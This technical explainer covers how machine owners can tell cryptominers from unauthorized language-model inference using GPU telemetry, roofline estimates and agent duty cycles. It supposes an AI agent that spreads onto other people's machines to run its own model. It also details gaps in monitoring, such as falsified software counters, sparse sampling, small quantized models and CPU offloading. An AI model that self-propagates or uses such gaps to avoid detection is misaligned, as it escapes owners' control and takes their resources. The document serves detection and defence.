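# Telling cryptomining from language-model inference on stolen hardware

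## The two workloads and how a GPU's activity is measured

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without their permission. It has been the usual way to make money from stolen computing power, since a mining program needs little more than processor time and an internet connection. Illicit inference, a newer possibility, is running a language model on hardware without the owner's permission. The intruder might be a person who wants to use a model for free, or an AI agent that has got onto other people's machines and runs its own model there.

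An unauthorized cryptominer or language model leaves a workload signature, which is the pattern a job makes in measurements of the machine such as power, memory and timing. To interpret that pattern, the machine's owner has to know what each job does and what the instruments measure, because several instruments have misleading names.

### Mining

A miner is a program that continuously repeats one calculation and earns money when a result meets a set condition. The developers' guide *Mining* explains that Bitcoin mining software builds an 80-byte summary of a proposed block of transactions, inserts an arbitrary number and computes a hash, a fixed-length value that can't be predicted without computing it. If the hash is below a target, the miner has found a block and collects the reward. Otherwise, it changes the number and tries again.

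A single machine rarely wins, so miners join pools. A pool sets an easier target and pays for every answer that meets it. These answers, called shares, are evidence of work done. If the pool's target is 100 times easier than the real one, miners find about 100 shares for each block, and each share can earn a hundredth of the payout. Pool mining transfers very little data. The guide puts a new job under the widely used Stratum protocol at about a kilobyte at most.

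The mining loop doesn't wait for a user. A miner has work from the moment it connects until it stops running, and because pay increases with the number of attempts, its operator has a good reason to run it at full capacity.

Bitcoin miners use purpose-built chips, so people using graphics cards mine other currencies. A current example is Pearl, whose scheme, cuPOW, consists mostly of matrix multiplication. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) describes the steps. The miner fills two large matrices with whole numbers between −64 and 64, commits to them by hashing them, adds noise derived from that commitment, multiplies the noisy matrices, and reduces the product to a hash. If the hash meets the target, the miner builds a proof and submits it.

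Matrix multiplication is also the main operation inside a language model, and Pearl's promoters advertise the mining as useful AI work. But Basu found no sign of inference code in the dominant mining program, and the network accepts matrices of random numbers. Still, because of cuPOW, an owner can no longer assume that miners hash and only AI programs multiply matrices.

### Inference and agents

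Inference means using a trained model to produce output. A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers fixed during training, and the GPU must work through them for every answer. It first processes the whole prompt (the prefill phase), then produces the answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time (the decode phase). In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) describe each decode step as computing one new token per request against a growing KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. When the answer is complete, the work stops until another prompt arrives.

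An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop with tools. When the model's output requests an action, such as running a command or fetching a web page, the program carries it out, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded this loop in about 4,300 real sessions with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. On average, a user request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. Tool calls took anywhere from milliseconds to hours. Those longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of the total time spent on tools.

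The share of time an agent spends waiting depends heavily on the task. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments took the largest share of the time or shared the lead with the model. In a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, where the agent must wait for its own experiments to finish, *IdleSpec* (2026) reports that tool time was more than 12.5 times the model's reasoning time.

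In most such studies the model runs on a provider's servers, so measurements on the agent's machine capture only part of the activity. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that, across several agent frameworks, this machine spent between about 47% and 78% of the run waiting for the remote model to answer. If the model runs on the same machine, that waiting time becomes GPU work. One would then expect the GPU to be busy while the model writes and mostly idle while the rest of the computer runs a tool.

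I would treat this stop-and-go rhythm only as a reasonable default. The recorded sessions include pauses while a human reads and types, which an agent working alone doesn't have. Several agents could also share one copy of a model, and one agent's requests would then fill some of the gaps between another's.

### What the readings measure

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does the same calculation on many numbers at once. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre card, contains 108 smaller processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The card has its own memory, called VRAM, where a model's weights must be stored for fast inference. It usually connects to the rest of the computer, called the host, over PCIe.

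Nvidia's management library, NVML, reports the state of the card, and the command nvidia-smi prints the same information. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector on nine of its signals, counting clock speed and PCIe traffic as two each. They could read these signals once a second without slowing the job. None of the signals contains information about a program's code, a model's weights or the text it processes. The definitions below follow Nvidia's nvidia-smi manual.

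| Reading | What it measures | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of the last sample period in which any program was running on the GPU | How hard the GPU is working |
| Memory utilization | Share of the same period in which VRAM was in the middle of a read or write | How full the memory is |
| Memory occupancy | How many gigabytes of VRAM are in reserve for programs or the driver | Memory in active use |
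| Power draw | Watts for the whole card, as a one-second average or the latest value | Useful calculation |
| Temperature | Degrees at the sensors on the card | Present load |
| Clock speeds | Current frequency of the SMs and of the memory | Amount of work |
| PCIe traffic | Megabytes per second between card and host over the last 20 milliseconds | Internet traffic |

GPU utilization is the figure most people look at first, and it measures time. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments (2026)* writes a measure of this kind as

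U = 100 × Σᵢ (eᵢ − sᵢ) / T

where sᵢ and eᵢ are the start and end of the i-th piece of work and T is the length of the observation. The size of the work appears nowhere in the formula. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, demonstrated the effect by running an endless loop on a varying number of an A100's SMs. A job on one SM out of 108 can read as 100% utilization. Some AMD hardware gives even less information. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, trained models on an AMD MI210 and got a reading of 100% at every batch size they tried, from the lightest load to the heaviest.

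An owner should expect a reading of 100% from a miner, but a language model may give the same reading while it is generating an answer. Readings taken over minutes or hours are more informative because they show the duty cycle, the fraction of time a job is active rather than waiting.

"Memory utilization" can refer to two different quantities. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines the driver's figure as, again, a share of time, measured over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and a second. Omnia's monitoring manual, *DCGM Metrics*, uses the term in roughly the same sense. Splunk's *GPU Metrics* defines "GPU Memory Utilization" as used memory divided by total memory, which is occupancy. An owner who sees "80% memory utilization" on a dashboard needs to find out which quantity it is before drawing any conclusion.

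This difference matters a great deal for telling an agent from a miner. Between prompts, a model's weights normally stay in VRAM because reloading them takes time, so occupancy stays high while both utilization figures drop towards zero. Someone who looked only at utilization would think the card was idle.

Memory occupancy is also an imperfect measure of activity. The driver reserves a little memory even when no program is active, and on systems where the operating system manages VRAM, memory may stay reserved after the program that requested it has ended. The driver's time-based counter does not measure memory-bandwidth utilization, the share of the memory's maximum data rate in use. It can show the memory as busy when only a small number of reads are spread over the whole sample period.

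Power draw is harder to misread, but it still does not track how much useful calculation a card is doing. Enskat and Wiesner found that a card running at about 1% of its maximum calculation rate could still draw more than half the power it drew under a heavy load. The card also lowers its clock speed to stay under a power limit, so two different heavy jobs can draw the same power.

Temperature follows power with a delay and depends on the fans and the room. Clock speeds fall when a card is idle, but also when it is too hot or at its power limit, so a low clock is ambiguous by itself, though nvidia-smi also reports why the clock is low. The PCIe figure covers 20 milliseconds, so a monitor that reads it once a second covers only a fiftieth of the time and can easily miss a short burst of traffic.

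Owners who set up DCGM, Nvidia's data-centre monitoring software, can get better measurements from hardware counters that require administrator rights. According to Nvidia's *Profiling*, the SM activity counter averages over all the SMs, so the one-SM job would register at about 1%. Another counter measures the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from VRAM, which is much closer to true bandwidth use than the driver's counter. Its practical ceiling is around 80%.

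Even these measures need careful interpretation. An SM activity of 20% can mean that a fifth of the SMs were working all the time or that all of them were working a fifth of the time. SMs waiting for data from memory also count as active. Using a more detailed profiler meant for developers, Siavashi and colleagues found a decode job with a compute reading of about 72%, even though half the rows in each block of matrix arithmetic held no real data.

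On Nvidia's Hopper generation and later, NVML itself provides newer counters that accumulate continuously and so miss no spikes. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the periodic samples behind nvidia-smi. Over four weeks on a cluster with 208 H100 cards, the older utilization figure correlated with power at 0.79, and the newer SM utilization at 0.95. Changing clock speeds badly distorted the new readings, one of them by about 28 percentage points on average, until the team corrected for the clock.

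### Noticing, identifying and judging

To detect a miner or a rogue model, an owner has to notice that the machine is busy, identify the kind of work, and judge whether anybody authorized it. These are separate tasks, and success at one helps little with the next.

Unauthorized work is easy to notice on a machine that should be idle, because almost any of the readings will show it if somebody looks. If the machine is already busy, the readings may show nothing unusual.

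Identifying a workload requires combining several readings. The Kempner Institute, a Harvard research centre, has a monitoring tool that classifies GPU activity with simple rules. *Workload Classification & Health States* lists 12 classes, and the tool assigns each GPU to the first one whose thresholds it meets. It labels a card "tensor-heavy compute" if the tensor cores (the circuits for matrix multiplication) are active at least 50% of the time and SM activity is at least 60%. The tool's documentation explains this class as AI training or large-scale inference, but a cuPOW miner that ran its multiplications on those cores would meet the same thresholds.

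The tool could also mislabel a language model that spends decode waiting for memory. The "memory-bound" class requires SM activity below 50%, but waiting counts as activity, so a model with busy memory, little tensor work and SM activity above 80% would be classed as "compute-heavy". This isn't a flaw in the tool, which is meant to show researchers where their programs are slow, but it means that a load class isn't enough to identify a program.

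GPU readings alone cannot show whether a job is authorised. If a researcher and an intruder run the same model on the same card with the same prompts, the readings will match, so an investigator also needs to know who started the job and with whose permission. Identifying the workload nearly settles the matter only when that kind of work does not belong on the machine at all, such as a language model on a payroll server. An alarm reveals less in an AI laboratory, where language models run routinely, because its usefulness depends on the base rate, meaning how common such work already is on the monitored machines.

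### Who is in a position to watch

An owner who also operates the machine has the most information, including every reading above, the finer counters, the list of running programs, the files, and knowledge of who is supposed to be doing what. An intruder with administrator rights can interfere with the software that reports this information, but a power meter at the wall does not depend on that software. Enskat and Wiesner compared wall readings with the power reported by two Nvidia cards. They found that wall power tracked the cards' reported power almost exactly, plus a constant amount for the rest of the computer. A large mismatch would therefore be worth investigating.

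A cloud provider rents out hardware it owns. Rahman and Tajdari assume in their cloud case that the tenant controls only the programs, while the provider controls the host's operating system, the virtualization layer and the hardware. The provider may then be able to measure both the physical GPU and the virtual one the tenant sees, as the framework in *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* does. When a customer divides a card into partitions, nvidia-smi reports no utilization for the card, but DCGM can still report on each partition. The provider's difficulty is judging whether the use is legitimate, because if a thief takes over a customer's account and starts a language model, the provider sees a paying customer running a language model.

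An outside auditor, such as a regulator, has less direct access to the machine. In the cases Rahman and Tajdari consider, the operator is the suspect and controls all the software, so the auditor needs hardware that prevents anyone from switching the counters off or feeding in false ones. With stolen hardware, the operator is the victim and has good reason to cooperate, which makes the auditor's task easier. Some of the necessary software already exists. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a fleet-monitoring agent (ordinary reporting software) that collects clock speeds, VRAM use, memory errors, network addresses and software versions from machines that their operators have enrolled. If nobody has enrolled a machine, such as a gaming PC in a spare room, only its owner monitors it.

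## What theory predicts for compute, memory and timing

An owner can estimate much of how a miner or a language model should behave before measuring either one. The estimate requires the number of calculations each job makes and the number of bytes it moves to or from memory. Memory limits the speed of a language model writing an answer to a single user. Several kinds of mining are not limited by calculation, although mining is commonly described that way.

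### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates the highest speed a program can reach on a given processor. It starts from arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves from memory. *RooflineBench* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

P = min(P_peak, I × B)

where P is the attainable speed in operations per second, P_peak is the processor's maximum, I is the arithmetic intensity and B is the memory bandwidth, the maximum rate at which memory can deliver data. On a graph of speed against intensity, this gives a sloping line that runs into a flat one, like a roof. The two lines meet at an intensity of P_peak / B. Below that crossover a program is memory-bound, because data arrives too slowly to keep the processor calculating. Above it, the program is compute-bound.

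An A100 with 80 GB of memory can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations a second (312 TFLOP/s) and move about 2.04 TB a second, so its crossover is about 153 operations per byte. A program that performs 10 operations per byte can't exceed 20.4 TFLOP/s on this card, which is under 7% of the maximum.

The crossover varies by machine. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates 20 operations per byte for a CPU with 1 TFLOP/s of compute and 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of small devices, puts a laptop graphics card at about 79. The crossover has risen over time because memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than calculating speed, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) points out. Nvidia's published figures give a crossover of about 295 for the H100, the A100's successor. The same memory-bound job therefore leaves a larger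 share of a newer card's calculating power unused.

The model gives ceilings, and a program can fall well short of both. If each read depends on the result of the previous one, the program may spend most of its time waiting for single items, leaving memory bandwidth unused. The compute ceiling also depends on the type of operation. The A100's 312 TFLOP/s is for matrix multiplication on its tensor cores. Hash functions use integer arithmetic, which runs on the ordinary cores at up to about 19.5 trillion operations a second. A hashing program can therefore be fully compute-bound while the tensor cores are idle.

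### Four mining algorithms

Bitcoin's SHA-256 fits the common picture of mining. For each attempt, the miner hashes the 80-byte block header twice, which takes a few thousand integer operations. The data is small enough to stay inside the processor, so arithmetic intensity is very high. A GPU doing this work would have busy SMs, idle tensor cores, very little VRAM in use and almost no memory traffic. Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* dates the impact of cryptominers to 2013, when a video games company allegedly mined bitcoin on its customers' machines. Bitcoin miners no longer use GPUs, so this is the signature an owner is least likely to see.

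Ethash, the algorithm Ethereum used until 2022, was designed to make memory the bottleneck so that purpose-built chips would lose their advantage. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash* specifies the procedure. The miner first generates a large table, the dataset. For each attempt, it hashes the block's header together with a chosen number, uses the result to select a 128-byte page of the dataset, mixes that page into a running value, and uses the new value to select the next page. It reads 64 pages this way, so each hash requires reading 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes.

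An RTX 3090, a gaming card, has a memory bandwidth of 936 GB/s. Dividing that by the 8,192 bytes read per hash gives a ceiling of about 114 million hashes a second, and faster arithmetic would not raise it. The mixing step takes one multiplication and one XOR for every four bytes, or half an operation per byte. The hashes at the beginning and end add only a few more.

A single Ethash calculation would spend most of its time waiting for memory, because each page's address depends on the page before it. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, a design for programmable chips, avoids this by running many hashes in parallel, which keeps the memory busy. A GPU achieves this with its thousands of threads. Ethash mining therefore saturates memory bandwidth while doing little arithmetic. A language model does the same when it generates text.

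Memory occupancy partly separates cryptomining from language-model inference. The Ethash dataset started at 1 GiB and grew by about 8 MiB every 30,000 blocks, reaching roughly 5 GiB by the time Ethereum mining ended. A large language model takes up ten times as much memory, but a small one does not.

Ethash isn't the only exception. *Equihash* describes a mining algorithm whose parallel versions are limited by memory bandwidth and whose reference implementation needs 700 MB. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1057* sets out ProgPoW, a variant of Ethash that doubles each read to 256 bytes and adds a changing sequence of random arithmetic. ProgPoW was designed to match what a commodity GPU offers, so it loads the arithmetic units and the memory together. Classifying a workload as compute-bound or memory-bound therefore wouldn't reliably identify such a miner.

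RandomX, the algorithm of the cryptocurrency Monero, is designed for CPUs. The specification that Debian distributes describes a simulated computer that runs randomly generated programs. Each hash uses eight programs of 256 instructions and runs each program 2,048 times, for a total of about 4.2 million instructions. Each run reads 64 bytes from a 2,080 MiB dataset in ordinary memory, so each hash reads 1 MiB from the dataset, or one byte for every four instructions.

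Each mining thread also has a 2 MiB working area, with smaller levels of 256 KiB and 16 KiB inside it. These sizes match the caches, the small, fast memories inside a CPU. According to the RandomX project's README, each thread needs that much cache, so a processor with 32 MiB of its largest cache can run about 16 threads efficiently, even if it has more cores. The README gives a limit of about 4,000 to 6,000 hashes a second per channel for DDR4, a common type of ordinary memory. At that rate, mining reads only 4 to 6 GB/s from the dataset, while a channel can deliver 20 GB/s or more for sequential reads. Scattered reads are slow because the processor waits for each one, a delay that the roofline formula leaves out.

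GPUs perform poorly on RandomX. A GPU normally hides memory delays by running thousands of threads, but each RandomX hash in progress needs its own 2 MiB, and an A100's 40 MB of on-chip cache fits only about 20. A Monero miner should therefore appear as a busy CPU with about 2 GiB of shared memory in use, and an owner who monitors only the GPU would not see it. RandomX's light mode reduces the memory to 256 MiB but is much slower. The algorithm's constants may also change. *Socio Technical Resilience in Monero* examines a second version, RandomX v2, which responds to new specialized mining hardware.

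### How cuPOW works

Pearl's cuPOW is the hardest of the four to tell from AI work, because both consist mainly of matrix multiplication. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, aimed to base mining on a calculation that somebody might want done anyway. A miner who chooses the matrices could pick easy ones, such as matrices full of zeros, so the scheme adds noise to them. A hash of the miner's matrices, A and B, and a fresh value from the network determines two noise matrices, E and F. The miner multiplies A + E by B + F in small square blocks, and the hash that has to meet the target covers the intermediate results of those blocks. A miner who wants the true product, A·B, subtracts A·F + E·(B + F) from the result.

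Removing the noise takes little compute because the noise has low rank. Each n × n noise matrix is the product of an n × r matrix and an r × n matrix, with r much smaller than n, so removing it takes on the order of n²r operations, compared with n³ for the main multiplication. With n = 131,072 and r = 128, n²r is about a thousandth of n³.

If the miner hashed only the final product, someone could fill A and B with zeros and multiply only E by F, which is quick because the noise is low-rank. Hashing the intermediate blocks prevents this, since each depends on two small blocks that look completely random whatever A and B contain. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can compute all these blocks substantially faster than by doing the multiplication. They also describe a version in which every block is a separate attempt at the target, so larger matrices give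 more attempts.

The roofline model predicts that a cuPOW miner will be compute-bound because its matrices are large. Basu reports that Pearl's production matrices have 131,072 rows each and contain one-byte numbers. If the chip loaded every number once and reused it fully, it would perform 131,072 operations per byte. Real programs must reload some data because the matrix doesn't fit on the chip, but they can lose most of that reuse and still exceed the A100's crossover for 8-bit integers, about 306 operations per byte. The miner should therefore have modest memory traffic and use a few gigabytes of VRAM. Basu's readings from working miners agree with these predictions.

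In principle, a miner could feed a language model's own matrices into the protocol and get both an answer and a chance at the reward. The readings would then look like inference because the hardware would be running it. This seems unlikely to be common. Basu estimates that combining the two would lower the mining rate by 10% to 30%. The scheme's low overhead also depends on both matrices being large. When a model writes for one user, it multiplies a large matrix by a single column of numbers, and adding fresh noise to the large matrix would alone take about as much computation as the multiplication.

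### Which coins matter on hijacked machines

Monero is the coin to expect on an ordinary server, because mining it can earn money with a CPU and no graphics card. *Hackers Abuse Microsoft SQL Servers to Deploy Monero Miner and Gh0st RAT* (Ahmed, 2026) describes its use on hijacked database servers. XMRig, the program most closely associated with Monero mining, appears in *Hackers Abuse GeoVision Camera Software at 13 Organizations* (Jungco, 2026). *PoeLLM Malware Infects 3,400+ Servers to Expand Crypto Mining Botnet* (The Hacker News, 2026) identifies it as one of two miners in a campaign against exposed AI servers. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of the campaign's victims were running AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama, so language-model activity is normal on those machines and mining is the anomaly.

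Thieves also look for graphics cards. The Hacker News describes a mining campaign whose operators disguised malware as system utilities such as HWMonitor and FurMark, probably to reach owners of high-performance GPUs, because each of those machines can earn more. Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022, according to *Dagger-Hashimoto*, a page on Ethereum's site, but some smaller coins still use relatives of Ethash, so the memory-bound signature has not disappeared.

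Pearl, the newer candidate, launched in late April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* reports that an RTX 5090 gaming card could earn about $33.80 a day before that figure fell by half. Basu found that miners who rent their hardware roughly break even. A thief pays neither rent nor electricity, so almost all the revenue would be profit. Pearl mining is therefore an obvious use for hijacked GPUs, but this inference rests on prices, not on any known case.

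The hardware also narrows the possibilities, because Pearl makes little sense without a graphics card. Basu's own miner processed 10.6 million blocks a second on a data-centre GPU and 1,283 on a server CPU. Of the 8,012 machines in Basu's sample of the network, fewer than 4% mined at the speed of an H100 or better. Most mined at the speed of gaming cards, which someone running a modest language model would also use.

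### A language model writing for one user

During decode, a language model's program reads essentially every weight once per token and performs about two operations on each, a multiplication and an addition. With 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each, that is about one operation per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives one to two. Both figures are far below the A100's crossover of 153, so decode is memory-bound on that GPU.

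A model with 27 billion parameters, or weights, fills 54 GB of VRAM at two bytes per weight. *EfficientRollout* (2026) approximates the time for a decode step as the larger of the time to move the data and the time to do the arithmetic. Moving 54 GB at 2.04 TB/s takes 26.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take less than 0.2 milliseconds at peak speed. The card can therefore produce at most about 38 tokens a second, using under 1% of its peak calculating speed. At the practical ceiling of around 80% of that bandwidth, the rate falls to about 30 tokens a second.

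The KV cache adds to the memory in use. For each token of text so far, the program stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer of the model. The size is

M = 2 × L × H × d × b × T

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel parts of a layer that store separate results), d the number of values per head, b the bytes per value and T the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 values each. At two bytes per value, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A text of 32,768 tokens takes 4 GiB.

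The program must read this cache as well as the weights for every new token, so decoding slows as the text gets longer. The 8B model's weights take about 16 GB, so on the A100 it can generate at most about 127 tokens a second with an empty cache and about 100 with a full 4 GiB cache. An agent appends every tool result to its text, so its cache should grow during a task and shrink when a new task begins. An owner may not see these changes in memory use, however, because many serving programs reserve a large block of VRAM at the start and divide it up internally.

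During prefill, the program processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it can load each weight once and use it for every token. With 16-bit weights, a prompt of N tokens allows roughly N operations per byte, so prefill on an A100 becomes compute-bound when the prompt is longer than about 153 tokens. Agents' prompts are usually far longer. Reading 10,000 tokens with the 27B model requires about 540 trillion operations, which take at least 1.7 seconds. Writing a 500-token answer then takes at least 13 seconds. Each call should begin with a short burst of heavy tensor-core work, followed by a longer period of heavy memory traffic.

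A cuPOW miner resembles the prefill burst at the start of inference, except that it doesn't stop. A single reading during prefill might not distinguish the two, but readings over half a minute should, unless the machine is serving so many long prompts that prefill is almost continuous.

The roofline formula predicts speed but doesn't directly predict power. Prefill should run close to the card's power limit. Most of the arithmetic units wait during decode, but it doesn't necessarily draw much less power, because moving data also takes energy. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* reports that average power on the two devices it tested stayed constant across inputs, even though they spent far longer on each decoded token. An owner should expect decode to draw much more power than an idle card, and shouldn't rely on power alone to separate it from mining.

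### Batching, compression and offloading

These predictions change, sometimes by a lot, if an intruder runs the model differently. Batching, which means producing tokens for several requests in the same step, changes them most. The program reads the weights once per step and uses them for every request, so with 16-bit weights a batch of 20 requests allows about 20 operations per byte read. By this estimate, the A100 would become compute-bound at a batch of about 153 requests.

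When the texts are long, the KV cache usually keeps decode from reaching the crossover, because each request needs its own cache. The 8B model leaves about 64 GB free on the A100, enough for roughly 15 requests of 32,768 tokens each. Even with all 15 running, decode would use only about 4% of the card's peak compute speed. A service handling many short requests can come much closer to the crossover, but an agent with a long working history is likely to remain memory-bound.

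Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the 27B model shrinks from 54 GB to 13.5 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card. The model's decoding limit on the A100 rises to about 151 tokens a second because the GPU has a quarter as much data to move. The arithmetic intensity rises to about four operations per byte, still far below the crossover. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025), a study of quantized models, attributes the low intensity to the fact that, for a single request, the program uses each weight it loads for only one token.

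Memory occupancy is a weaker clue when the model is small. Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits needs about 4 GB for its weights, roughly as much as an Ethash dataset or a Pearl miner, so an alarm set at 20 GB would miss it. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so their occupancy is a poor guide to their memory traffic. A model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token, would fill 60 GB at 16 bits but read only about 6 GB per token.

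If the model doesn't fit in VRAM, the program can keep part of it in ordinary memory, which is called offloading, but this makes inference much slower. Copying 54 GB to the card for every token over a PCIe connection of about 32 GB/s would take 1.7 seconds, and measured PCIe traffic would stay near its maximum while the model generated text. Ordinary mining doesn't need such sustained transfers.

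The program can instead leave the offloaded weights in ordinary memory and have the CPU do the computation for them. Suppose half of the 54 GB sits in VRAM and half in ordinary memory with a bandwidth of 50 GB/s. For each token, the GPU needs 13 milliseconds for its half of the weights and the CPU needs 540. The GPU would be busy about 2% of the time, even while the model generated text continuously.

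A model that runs entirely on the CPU leaves the GPU idle and keeps the CPU busy, as a Monero miner does. But at 4 bits, the 27B model would occupy at least 13.5 GB of system memory and read that memory in long sequences at close to full bandwidth, while RandomX occupies only about 2 GiB. With 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the model could generate at most about 3.7 tokens a second. An agent could still work at that speed, though slowly, so the lack of a good graphics card doesn't rule out illicit inference.

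### How much of the time an agent is active

A miner's duty cycle is close to 100%. For an agent with a model to itself, the duty cycle is

D = t_model / (t_model + t_wait)

where t_model is the time the model spends reading and writing, and t_wait is the time it waits for tools or anything else. Suppose an agent using the 27B model on an A100 reads 2,000 tokens of new tool output, writes 500 tokens, and then waits 20 seconds for the next tool. If the program has kept the cache from earlier steps, reading takes at least 0.35 seconds and writing 13.2 seconds. The duty cycle is 13.6 / 33.6, or about 40%.

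Faster inference lowers the duty cycle. With 4-bit weights, the same step takes about 3.7 seconds of model time, and the duty cycle falls to 15%. Slower tools also lower it. For the machine-learning benchmark where tools took 12.5 times as long as the model's reasoning, the formula gives about 7%. An agent that only starts long jobs and checks on them could leave the GPU idle for nearly the whole day.

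How often the monitor records GPU use affects whether an owner can see this pattern. In the 40% example, a full cycle takes 34 seconds, so readings taken every second would show the GPU switching between busy and idle. One-minute averages would show a fairly steady load of about 40%. That load would still differ from a miner's at full speed, but it would no longer look like an agent's, and a miner set to run at reduced speed might give a similar average.

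When several agents share one model, the GPU can serve some while others wait. If N agents work independently and each uses the GPU for a fraction D of the time, the GPU is idle for a fraction (1 − D)^N. With D at 40%, one agent leaves the GPU idle 60% of the time, five leave it idle about 8%, and ten leave it idle 0.6%. GPU utilization for ten agents would therefore stay near 100%, much as it does for a miner. Their requests don't slow one another much, because a memory-bound program can serve a small batch in almost the same time as a single request. If the agents all wait for the same tool, or for instructions from one lead agent, the idle periods return.

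A hijacked GPU that serves a model to agents on many other machines would therefore not show the stop-and-go rhythm, and its owner would have to rely on other differences, mainly the size of the weights in memory and the heavy memory traffic. An agent that runs on only one machine is easier to recognize by its rhythm, but it has fewer active periods for the owner to notice.

### Predictions for each reading

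In the opposite case, a loaded model sits idle and produces the most unusual combination, with tens of gigabytes of VRAM in use and no activity. A miner has no reason to hold that much memory while idle. The combination may not last, because some programs unload a model after a few minutes without requests. VRAM use would then drop, and it would rise again at the next request, with a burst of PCIe traffic as the weights reload.

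The predictions below assume that the model fits in VRAM and serves one agent. During prefill, the tensor cores would be busy and memory traffic would be lower than in the column for writing. Predictions for a SHA-256 miner would be similar to those in the Pearl column, except that its tensor cores would be idle and it would use hardly any memory.

| Reading | Ethash-type miner | Pearl miner (cuPOW) | Monero miner (RandomX on the CPU) | Model writing for one agent | Model loaded but idle |
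|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near zero | Near 100% | Zero |
| Driver's memory utilization | High | Low to moderate | Near zero | High | Zero |
| Memory occupancy (VRAM) | A few GB | A few GB | Almost none | Weights plus KV cache: about 4 GB to over 54 GB in the examples | The same as while writing |
| Memory-bandwidth utilization | Near the practical ceiling | Low | Near zero | Near the practical ceiling | Zero |
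| SM activity | High, mostly waiting for data | High, mostly calculating | Near zero | High, mostly waiting for data | Zero |
| Tensor cores | Idle | Busy, if the program uses them | Idle | Lightly used | Idle |
| Power draw | High | Near the card's limit | GPU near idle, CPU high | Well above idle | Near idle |
| Temperature | High and steady | High and steady | CPU high, GPU low | Rises and falls with the agent's steps | Low |
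| Clock speeds | High | High, or lower at the power limit | GPU low | High | Low, unless a setting keeps them up |
| PCIe traffic | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero after loading | Near zero |
| CPU load | Low | Low | High on many cores | Low, then higher if tools run on the same machine | Low |
| Pattern over hours | Constant | Constant | Constant | Stop-and-go; steadier with more agents | No activity while memory stays full |

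## Bench measurements of miners and language models

Measured miners and language models mostly behave as the roofline model predicts, but the measurements have large gaps. Several groups have recorded the power draw of language models in detail because data-centre planners need to know how much electricity AI will use. Readings from working miners are scarcer and come from different cards, so the two are hard to compare directly.

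### Pearl miners on two cards

Basu mined Pearl on an RTX 3090 and an MI300X, an AMD data-centre card, and checked each card with its standard monitoring tool. GPU utilization was 95% to 100%, VRAM use was 2.7 to 3.7 GB, and memory-bandwidth utilization stayed below 30%. All three figures fit the predictions for cuPOW. The MI300X has 192 GB of memory, so the miner left about 98% of it empty.

True bandwidth use on the RTX 3090 may have been even lower, because Basu's figure probably comes from the driver's time-based counter on that card. Basu also gives one range for two very different cards and doesn't say how many readings it covers.

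Basu didn't measure power but estimated that the whole Pearl network draws 112 MW. This is exactly 350 W, the RTX 3090's rated power, for each of the network's 320,000 "RTX 3090 equivalents", so Basu appears to have assumed that every card runs at its limit.

The phases of the mining loop are short. In each round on the MI300X, Basu's own miner spent 44 milliseconds hashing, 38 generating noise and 14 checking results, in addition to doing the multiplication. A monitor that takes one reading a second would show a constant load.

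Basu compares the miner with an expected, not measured, profile of language-model inference: 16 to 40 GB of VRAM for the weights, 60% to 80% of memory bandwidth in use, and regular phases of low compute. Basu acknowledges that a small model would need little VRAM. The expected bandwidth fits poorly with the inference Basu had in mind, which was serving large batches with matrices as big as Pearl's. By the roofline estimate, a model processing 131,072 tokens at once would be compute-bound. The bandwidth figure is more plausible for a model generating text for one or a few users.

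### Miners on a card that is already busy

In *GPU in the Blind Spot*, Puspa and Chowdhury (2025) ran a mining program called T-Rex in the background on an RTX 2060 graphics card. The card was already analysing several video streams with YOLOv8, a neural network that recognizes objects in images. Mining cut the video task's frame rate by 50% and raised the card's power draw by as much as 90%.

An owner who knows what the card normally draws would almost certainly notice such a change. But the 90% figure compares the miner and the video task running together with the video task alone, so it depends on how lightly the video task loaded the card and doesn't give the miner's own power draw. YOLOv8 isn't a language model, so the test can't show how to tell a language model from a miner.

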